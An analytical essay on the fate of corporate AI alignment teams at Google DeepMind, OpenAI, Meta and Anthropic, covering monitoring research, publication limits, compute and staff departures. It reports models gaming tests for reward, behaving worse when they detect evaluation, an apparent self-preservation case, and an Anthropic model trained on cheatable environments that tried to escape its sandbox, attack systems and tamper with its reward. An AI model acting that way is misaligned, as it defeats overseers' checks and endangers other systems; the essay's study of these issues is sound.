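In April 2025 the group published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper setting out its whole plan. Earlier that year, Shah had said the planned roadmap would go beyond the capabilities covered by the Framework, but not as far as superintelligence. In a post about the approach, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a monitor watching an AI system should detect when it is unsure whether an action is safe, and then reject the action or flag it for further review. The post also mentions an AGI Safety Council led by Legg.

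One method in the plan is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. If developers reward it only when the program passes, it can learn to write very easy tests. Under MONA, the model's reward for writing the tests depends on whether an overseer thinks they are a good step towards a working program, and passing them later adds nothing to that reward. The model therefore has no reason to set up a trick that would earn it more reward later, even one the overseer would have missed. However, it may also miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise.

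The largest change since 2024 is that the group now works much more on monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that the prevailing opinion they heard a couple of years earlier was that this text was of little use because it did not reliably reflect how a model reached its answer. The group argued that this was mainly true of easy tasks. On a hard task, a model needs the written steps to get the right answer, much as most people need paper for long division, so the steps should give a monitor useful information. The group tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

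Chain-of-thought monitoring only works for models that reason in readable text, and a future design might do much of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. The group developed a measure of how much reasoning a given design can do without writing it in readable text, and published a separate plan for controlling AI systems when monitors can no longer rely on the chain of thought.

### Why the group gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders

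At any point inside a language model, its internal state is a long list of numbers, x, that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns x into a much longer list, f, in which almost every number is zero, and then uses f to rebuild the original. Calling the rebuilt version x̂, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

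The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. S(f) measures how much of the list f is in use, and λ sets its weight. Researchers hope that if only a few entries are active at once, each will stand for something recognisable, such as French text or a request for medical advice.

The group had invested a lot in this method, developing two improved designs and releasing Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two small Google models. It then tested whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request unlike the training examples.

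The competing method, a linear probe, is much simpler. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For example, if x is (2, −1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and the constant is −2, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. A positive score could mean "harmful". Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. They wrote that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment" because of this result and parallel work. Sparse autoencoders lose some information when they reconstruct a model's activations, and the lost information may include what a detector needs.

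*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers did not rule out other uses. Two of the five, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

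The published evidence suggests that scientific results were the immediate reason for the change. Researchers who had spent years on a method reported, against their own interest, that a much simpler one had outperformed it. Shah and Farquhar later gave the same explanation, writing that the group had tried sparse autoencoders on a variety of tasks with mostly negative results.

But product needs probably influenced which results mattered. Google needs to detect harmful requests to Gemini, and a method that does this badly can still help scientists understand a model. The group also set up an applied interpretability subteam, which, according to *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment team is hiring*, would use models' internals to make them safer in production. Probes later became part of Gemini's defences against misuse. If the group had judged sparse autoencoders only by what they taught researchers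 about neural networks, it might have kept working on them longer.

DeepMind continued some work on sparse autoencoders, later releasing Gemma Scope 2, which includes them for the newer Gemma 3 models. It also began investigating why models behave suspiciously. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions.

### The alignment group moves closer to Gemini

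The group used to avoid work that was a current priority for Gemini. Shah and Farquhar explain that such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the risks of future systems. The group has now set up an area called Deep Alignment, in which it chooses projects likely to matter for future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into the product. Shah and Farquhar expect implementation to take up a growing share of the group's effort.

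They give three reasons. Today's models may be similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so methods that work now might carry over. Choices made now could also affect how later systems behave. And if a near-future Gemini model starts doing much of the research on its successors, the group will need to have made that model safe.

This looks like what happened to FAIR, which Meta told to supply ideas for its next language models, but there is a good reason to judge it differently. A safeguard protects people only if it is installed, whereas a new theory of how images work is still a scientific result if no product uses it. Installing safeguards is also difficult. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said the main problem was implementation rather than a lack of ideas, because safety features have to fit hundreds of other requirements for Gemini and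 changing one thing can have unpredictable effects on others.

The group also seems to have had some choice about the change. In 2025 Shah wrote that most members chose their own projects, as long as they could persuade him the work would help and find enough people to join. He guessed that his own views accounted for about half of the group's priorities. FAIR's researchers had similar freedom in its early years but lost much of it when Meta reorganised. Shah's team depends on the support of managers above him.

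Working on Gemini could crowd out research that matters only for much more capable systems. Shah conceded in 2025 that more urgent matters constantly put pressure on safety work at Google, and that this was at least somewhat of a problem. But he and Farquhar also think their focus on future systems probably made them late to some useful work on current ones. They still plan to invest in amplified oversight, and they call alignment the only approach they know of that might work for very powerful AI.

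### Where did Google move its responsibility staff?

In April 2024, Google moved its remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind, along with the responsible-AI teams from Google Research. Pichai told employees that the move would put the responsible-AI teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central team that was expanding its testing of AI. Pichai wanted clearer accountability at each stage and faster exchange of information between the people working on models, products and users' problems. Google was also standardising the checks that AI features had to pass before launch.

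A reviewer who doesn't see a model until a week before launch has missed the period when changes were still fairly easy to make, and may have to choose between approving the model and causing an expensive delay.

In 2026 Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer was due by early September, a few weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. We don't know how many of its members had come from Google Research in 2024.

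Some of Google's safety researchers thought moving out of the lab would make their research less independent and limit their access to the people developing Gemini, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email and message boards. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises that report. Without that access, the researchers might not know which questions to ask. A few were worried enough to request transfers to research teams staying in the lab, but Google refused.

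Google said that many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said its work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing power and its headcount, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, which summarised a report by Quartz. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important and supported.

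Taking reviewers out of the lab made some sense, because a team inside Google DeepMind reported to executives who wanted to release Gemini quickly. But global affairs has its own interest in the results. If the team found that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon while the division was telling a government that stricter rules were unnecessary, the finding would be awkward for the team's new managers, even if they had no interest in the launch date. If Google's aim had been independence, a division that reported directly to Alphabet's board would have been a better choice.

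The move also conflicts with Pichai's reasoning in 2024. If being close to the developers helped responsibility staff then, Google needs to explain why that closeness matters less now, or how King's team will get the same benefit from another division. Her promises about headcount and publication are the easiest for outsiders to check over the next few years. Only Google's employees will know whether the team has to wait longer for computing power or hears about new models later than before.

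### Is the alignment group still in Google DeepMind?

Someone who read only the headline of DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) could confuse the two groups and think that Google had sent its alignment researchers to work with lobbyists. The article's first sentence correctly identifies the people moving as the responsibility team.

The alignment group is very probably still in Google DeepMind. It was there in July 2026, according to its own posts. On 14 August, nine days after Google announced the lab's new leadership, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a job in the group and listed it under DeepMind. The advertisement appeared before the responsibility team moved in September, so it can't rule out a later transfer. But reports of that move describe only the responsibility team, and some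 of that team's members wanted to join research teams that would stay in the lab.

| | Alignment group | Responsibility team |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 to 50 in 2024 | About 90 in 2026 |
| Leader in summer 2026 | Rohin Shah | Helen King |
| Main work | Methods for making advanced AI reliable, and ways to monitor it | Tests for weapons risks, and studies of how chatbots affect people |
| Home before September 2026 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
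| Home afterwards | Very probably Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

The groups' work overlaps more than the table suggests. Shah and Farquhar write that the alignment group once did most of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, and that a huge number of teams across Google now contribute to it. The responsibility team's weapons tests concern the kind of severe harm the Framework is meant to prevent. If moving that team makes its tests worse, the alignment group could lose useful information even if it isn't moved itself.

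### Did safety papers escape the publication limits?

The alignment group has continued to publish a lot. Shah and Farquhar's summary names more than 20 papers, posts and tools from the two years to July 2026, nearly all about language models. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers about generative AI, so Google either didn't consider most of this work strategic or released it after a delay.

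The only comparison with other companies is very rough. Shah wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety over 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had published fewer. He thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than his, which would mean that his team published more papers per person. He gave no totals, called the method "very dumb" and acknowledged that it ignored the papers' quality and all unpublished work. The comparison also ends before the press reported the embargo in April 2025.

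Some of the group's papers are unflattering to Google. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reported that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised that it was in a test, because it interpreted the test as being about strategy. Former DeepMind scientists had accused the lab of holding back studies that made Gemini look weak, but it didn't block this one. The lab might still have been more likely to block a comparison in which OpenAI's model beats Gemini, since customers could use it to choose between the two.

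The earlier inequality suggests why many safety papers would pass review. A competitor who learns how to monitor an AI system probably won't take many of Google's customers, so p × L is small. Publishing also attracts recruits, and it can persuade other companies and governments to adopt methods Google already uses. Google would risk much more by publishing a paper that reveals how it trained Gemini, even if the paper was about safety.

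Shah and Farquhar write that most of the group's contribution to Google's safeguards is unpublished, although it did publish some lessons from building probes for Gemini. Secrecy can make sense here even without competitors, because people who know exactly how a detector works can look for ways around it. Most of the recent debate experiments are also unpublished so far, but the researchers don't say whether that is because of the review or because the work is unfinished.

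Shah wrote in 2025 that Google's bureaucracy caused his team significant delays and sometimes tried to block things for "silly reasons", though the team could usually work on something else in the meantime and appeal to senior people when it mattered. Such appeals may be easier for an alignment group sponsored by a co-founder than for other researchers.

Group members can also share ideas with researchers outside the company. In 2025 about ten of them were doing substantial mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar counted more than 70 outside projects in two years. Work on publicly available models involves few Google secrets, but outsiders can't study the newest version of Gemini this way.

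Google hasn't stopped its alignment group from publishing, and there is no good evidence that the limits on publishing have greatly reduced the group's output. But we can't say that safety papers were unaffected without knowing how long the reviews took and which papers failed them.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can let its safety researchers publish and still be slow to report on its own products. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, then published a simplified six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

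At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government institutes had helped test them. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking these promises. They complained about the delay, the lack of detail on outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part.

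Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. That statement answered one of the lawmakers' questions five months after the launch.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google called the first public version a preview and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final one. But if a company lets the public use a preview for three months before publishing a report, people can misuse a dangerous model during those months just as easily as afterwards. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, which is sensible for a report about risks to the public.

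The delay doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, because a team can finish its tests on time without controlling when the company publishes the results. In 2024 Shah and colleagues said they took pride in setting the standard for openness about such evaluations. It isn't clear from the published accounts who delayed the report. Google later published a separate report on how it had applied the Frontier Safety Framework, the alignment group's policy, to Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model.

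### The dispute over non-disparagement contracts

In autumn 2026 some Google DeepMind employees in Britain objected to a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

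Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Two told the Washington Post that it could stop people from warning the public about AI. One of them said the public often has no other way to learn about possible harms, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

On 30 October an executive told employees that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer included the part that applied after employment, and that the company had always encouraged open discussion of safety. Google also said staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. It didn't say whether it would change existing contracts.

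| | While working at Google | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New employees | The restriction remains | Google has removed the restriction |
| Existing employees with the clause | The restriction remains | The contract still forbids criticism, but Google says it won't enforce this |

British law already voids any part of an employment contract that tries to stop a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of another legal duty, a danger to health and safety, or certain other kinds of wrongdoing. A researcher who reveals that Google ignored a dangerous test result would have a good claim to protection. One who says that the alignment group is too small, or that the lab releases models too quickly, might not, because that is more an opinion than evidence of wrongdoing.

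An informal promise not to enforce a contract protects employees less than a new contract would, because a later executive could change the policy. The clause can also discourage people even if no court would uphold it, since few employees want to pay a lawyer to find out. One employee told the Washington Post that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced*).

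The two resignations were about military work, so they are not evidence that Google mistreated its alignment researchers. But if some of those researchers have signed the clause, their lack of public complaints is weak evidence that they are satisfied. The alignment group does admit to problems such as bureaucracy in its posts, but current employees write those posts, often to recruit.

### What happened at Meta?

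Meta reportedly broke up its separate responsible-AI team in 2023, the year it set up GenAI. The company might have spread its reviewers among the product teams, where they would see models early but answer to managers who want to launch them, or it might have done less responsible-AI work overall. The break-up alone doesn't show which happened.

Nolan reports that the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety researchers criticised both. This evidence is indirect, since reviewers may have worked on Llama 4 without publishing anything, but it gave outsiders little reason to think that spreading responsibility across the company had improved Meta's safety reporting.

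Meta's reporting improved in 2026 with the Muse Spark models. The work on them also went beyond ordinary misuse checks to examine Muse Spark's tendency to recognise tests, which alignment researchers also study. This suggests that Meta still has people who can do such research, or works with outsiders who can.

A safety report attached to a new model mostly describes that model. Meta could produce a good one without supporting any research that takes longer than the time between two releases, so such a report doesn't show whether Meta's safety researchers have a lasting team of their own. Google's alignment group has published the names of its leaders, its growth rates and a long-term plan, so outsiders can see when its priorities change.

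## Is this history a good guide to the future of alignment teams?

Google DeepMind's alignment group has avoided most of what happened to FAIR, but FAIR also had many good years before Meta began to take away its freedom. The history of the three labs is a good guide to some of the pressures on alignment teams, especially competition for computing power and dependence on a few senior people, but a worse guide to whether companies will let these teams publish. OpenAI and Anthropic offer more direct evidence, though their alignment teams have short and very different histories.

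### Are the three labs the closest comparator?

A comparator is a past case that people use to predict how a present one will turn out. It works best when both cases have similar employers, staff, funding, rivals and output, because these largely determine what an employer gains from research.

| | Alignment team at an AI company | Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR | Bell Labs before 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
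| Employer | A company that sells or gives away AI models | An internet company that came to depend on AI | A telephone monopoly |
| Staff | Machine-learning researchers whom rivals want to hire | The same | Scientists and engineers from many fields |
| Funding | Investors, model sales or advertising | Mostly advertising | Telephone charges that regulators approved |
| Rivals | Several, from the start | Few that mattered until 2022, then several | Almost none in telephone service |
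| Output | Ways to make models reliable and to check them | Better models, tools and scientific results | Telephone technology and basic science |

The three labs and alignment teams have similar employers and staff, and Google DeepMind houses one of the main alignment groups. They differ most in what they produce, which matters because rivals can't use most safety papers to take a company's customers.

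Bell Labs matches on fewer points. Its owner, AT&T, could recover the cost of research through its telephone charges. When Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, no competing telephone company could use it to take AT&T's customers, so p × L in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Some of the lab's openness was also compulsory, because an antitrust settlement in 1956 required AT&T to license its existing patents to most American companies without royalties.

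AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in the 1984 break-up, but long-term research at Bell Labs didn't stop at once. LeCun's work on reading digits, for example, came after the break-up. AT&T handed most of the lab to a new company, Lucent, in 1996. A lab can therefore continue for at least a while after losing the protected income that made it possible.

Google's search business gave Brain and DeepMind similar protection until ChatGPT appeared. Most alignment teams at AI companies have never had such protection. OpenAI announced its best-known alignment team in July 2023, when the company was already competing with Google. Such a team can't suddenly lose its protection as the older labs did, but it also doesn't have a protected decade in which to build a reputation.

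Among the older corporate labs, Brain, DeepMind and FAIR are a closer comparison for future alignment teams than Bell Labs is. Alignment teams that have already been through a few years of competition are an even closer one.

### How would the same pressures affect an alignment team?

Five pressures affected the three labs, and each should work somewhat differently on an alignment team.

| Pressure | Likely effect on an alignment team | What would show it |
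|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain from papers | Weaker for most results, but strong for anything that reveals a model's design | Long delays or missing details in papers about the newest models |
| Teams compete for computing power | Stronger | The computing time a team asked for and the time it received |
| Promotion follows products | Different, because it pulls the team towards current models | Who gets promoted, and how many projects concern systems that don't exist yet |
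| Reporting lines move | Different, because a move can help or harm | Whether the team keeps its staff, budget and access to models |
| Senior staff leave | Stronger for the team, weaker for the field | Whether projects continue, and whether the leavers still work on alignment |

A company can gain when its rivals adopt a safety method, which the earlier inequality leaves out. Call this benefit S, so that the company should publish if

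R + A + T + S > p × L

Suppose a serious accident at a rival would cost the company $500 million by bringing new restrictions and frightening customers. If publishing a method lowers the chance of the accident by two percentage points, it saves the company an expected $10 million. Suppose publishing also brings $6 million in other gains, and the expected loss to rivals is $10 million. The gains total $16 million, so the company should publish, whereas the other gains alone would not justify it. The company may still publish less than would be best for everyone, because it counts only its own share of the benefit from avoiding the accident.

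Computing power is a harder problem. An alignment team that studies the newest models needs the same chips as the people who train them and the customers who use them. Customers pay immediately and a better model brings in money within months, while the benefit of alignment research may be that an accident doesn't happen.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where a lab should get extra computing power for safety. If the lab takes it from customers, they get worse service now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If the lab takes it from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. When customers would gain a great deal from the finished models, the loss is smaller if the lab takes the computing power from current service.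 When that gain is below a certain threshold, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

In the model's baseline case, a lab that takes computing power from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan also assumes a regulator that wants to minimise the danger, but inside a company, the people who serve customers and the people who build the next model both have strong commercial arguments for keeping their chips.

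There is no published evidence on who gets promoted in alignment teams. If promotion did depend on products, researchers would probably move toward problems that affect current products. A researcher who stops this year's model from tampering with software tests can point to happier customers, but one who studies how to supervise a system far more intelligent than people has nothing comparable to show. The team could grow while doing less and less work on supervising such systems.

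A new reporting line is also hard to interpret. An alignment team that moves closer to the people who train models may find it easier to get its methods adopted, or it may get a manager whom the company judges by release dates. FAIR moved several times and lost influence, but outsiders could not have inferred that loss from the moves alone.

Losing senior staff should hurt an alignment team more than a large lab, because the team has fewer people who can argue for it with executives. But alignment researchers who leave can often continue the same work at another company, where much of what they learned about preventing accidents is still useful.

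### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge amount of computing power. OpenAI would test its methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the researchers could detect the misalignment. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

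OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company never told the team exactly how to calculate the 20%. One source said the pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year.

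| Year | Total capacity | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Even on the generous reading, the team's share of the total would have become small as the company grew.

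The six people who spoke to Kahn said the team did not get close to the promised amount of computing power, however the promise was interpreted. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. The team still did some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to the claims. All six sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

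Five of the sources said Superalignment's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win it more chips. If that was the main cause, the shortage came mostly from one boardroom fight, and the case is weaker evidence about alignment teams in general. But another source said the shortages had existed from the beginning, which would make the case stronger evidence of ordinary competition for chips.

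Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the work would become part of wider research efforts. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said they wanted to do more safety work, but they emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about making future models safe. We would expect this shift if the company judged research by its value to products.

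More people left afterwards. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. The field lost less than OpenAI did, since Leike soon joined Anthropic and continued his alignment work there.

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers had trouble publishing too. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Miles Brundage, who was leaving the company, had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. A paper like Toner's gives rivals no technical help but can embarrass the company, so S and a small p × L would not protect the paper.

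### What has happened at OpenAI since?

OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work. In February 2026 it disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, according to Gizmodo. Achiam resigned in July.

That month Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Her new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

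Glaese was also the company's head of alignment, so the change gave someone from alignment authority over more of OpenAI's safety work. That doesn't look much like FAIR's decline. But the same executive was now responsible for both research progress and safety, and could face pressure to favour research progress.

The departures were part of a wider turnover. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer and Altman's deputy also left around the same time, as the company prepared to go public. Heidecke's exit would be stronger evidence about safety work if only safety leaders had left.

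The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, and divided the work among existing teams. But OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed, with separate leaders for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Both accounts describe the work as split by subject. They disagree about whether the result is still a team, but it would be more useful to know whether anyone can still delay a release because several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

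In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers told colleagues that OpenAI had put its corporate interests ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Korbak and Balesni had been worried about new designs that could make chain-of-thought monitoring harder, and Balesni had written a proposal for companies to avoid them. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company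 secrets first.

All three denied leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denied being the source of a published leak. Wang's case was partly separate, because she said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation.

Still, the dispute shows why spillovers can be a more serious problem for alignment than the small value of most safety papers to competitors would suggest. An outsider who wants to know whether people can monitor a model may need to understand its design, which is also what a competitor most wants to know. By contrast, a robotics researcher at FAIR rarely needed to discuss Meta's most valuable secret with another organisation.

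OpenAI has not abandoned safety work. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Aleksander Madry, who once led Preparedness, left in May and returned in October because he thought safety had to become a central priority. But David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for major releases, resigned the same month and wrote that the company's culture was broken. Madry's return is a good reason not to treat every departure as a permanent loss, but we can't infer from it whether a team will get enough computing power.

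### Is Anthropic a counter-example?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety a large part of its purpose. The company has kept publishing alignment research as its revenue has grown, and some of this research is about weaknesses in how it trains its own models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to interfere with the program that calculated its reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same tests.

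The experiment suggests that cheating during training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic gave away something of value by publishing this finding, because competitors can use it to improve their own training. But the finding also makes Anthropic's quality checks look worthwhile, so it is easier to publish than a result showing that those checks had failed. The company did admit that flawed environments had got past its reviewers.

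The post also shows alignment problems interrupting model production. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training for one model after it showed signs of cheating. In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. An alignment team has much more influence when its findings can stop a training run.

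Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a drive that began in early April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Meta, by contrast, cut a research lab while protecting the team that built its models. But Anthropic's move was temporary, and the engineers were not assigned to alignment research. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The move is evidence that Anthropic will give up some product work to reduce a risk, but it is little evidence of how well the company supports alignment research.

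At the end of November Anthropic announced a larger change. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These included some of its senior technical leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

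This is a fairly strong counter-example to the idea that commercial pressure always pulls staff towards products. Amodei said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could matter a good deal to Anthropic. But we don't yet know whether the staff will stay in their new jobs, or whether investors will be as patient after a bad quarter.

Evidence on computing power is less encouraging. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers a single week, and the total excludes the computing power that serves customers, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's promised 20%. A company can also be serious about safety and still use most of its research computing for other things. Publishing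 such a figure every quarter could show whether the November changes had any effect.

Critics think Anthropic gets too much credit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes the company's large purchases of computing power and its decision to drop earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't adequately assure safety. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that many of these costs were real but considers the company's safety culture inadequate.

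Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because many of its researchers probably joined for its emphasis on safety. If it keeps a strong alignment team, that shows a company can do so under competition, but not that Google or Meta would.

### The case for the analogy

The labs' history is most useful as a warning about relying on promises. DeepMind had a contract with Google, and Superalignment had a public promise of computing power, but the parent company or its leaders controlled the money and could decide how far to honor those commitments. An alignment team is in a similar position when its budget depends on executives who want to release a model quickly, even if those executives care about safety.

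Superalignment also lost its position faster than FAIR did. FAIR existed for about ten years before Meta gave its language models to a product group, while OpenAI announced and dissolved Superalignment within a year. OpenAI did this even though the team's work was supposed to protect people from the company's future products.

A company can weaken alignment research without opposing it. It can keep refusing small requests for chips because customers need them more that month, and it can choose not to replace researchers who leave. Former FAIR employees described a gradual loss of this kind, and each of Meta's decisions might have looked reasonable at the time.

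### The case against the analogy

Some alignment research is a product requirement. Customers who let a model write software or handle their accounts need it to follow instructions and report its mistakes honestly, so a company that sells such a model has a commercial reason to employ people who can stop it from cheating. Facebook, by contrast, could run its social network without most of FAIR's research.

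This reason is strongest for the models a company sells now and much weaker for methods that would matter only once AI systems could deceive their developers for months without being caught. A team that makes current models reliable could therefore thrive while another team at the same company, preparing for more dangerous systems, shrinks.

Alignment also differs in that rivals cooperate on it. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should keep models' written reasoning readable. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A developer loses less by giving up a faster but less readable design if its competitors give it up too, so it has a reason to share research that supports such an agreement.

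Incidents have increased the demand for safety work. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that has just had to explain such a break-in will find it harder to cut its safety staff. Laws could have a longer-lasting effect. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Rules like these would require safety work even after people had forgotten the incidents.

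But neither incidents nor laws necessarily create demand for long-term alignment research. Many of Anthropic's first responses to the July incidents were better-isolated test environments and programs to detect attempted escapes. Those measures were urgent and sensible, but they would not explain why a model tried to escape or ensure that a more capable successor wouldn't try.

The three labs are also too few to support a confident prediction. Suppose we know nothing beforehand about how often companies turn research labs towards products, and treat the labs as three independent cases that all went the same way. A standard formula, Laplace's rule, then estimates the chance that the next lab will follow:

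(number that changed + 1) / (number observed + 2) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

But Google owned two of the labs and merged them, and Google and Meta were both responding to OpenAI. The companies also hired from each other and watched each other's decisions. If the three cases are really one event, the same formula gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%. Even this may be too high, since people study these labs partly because they changed. A fair sample would also include less famous labs that changed little.

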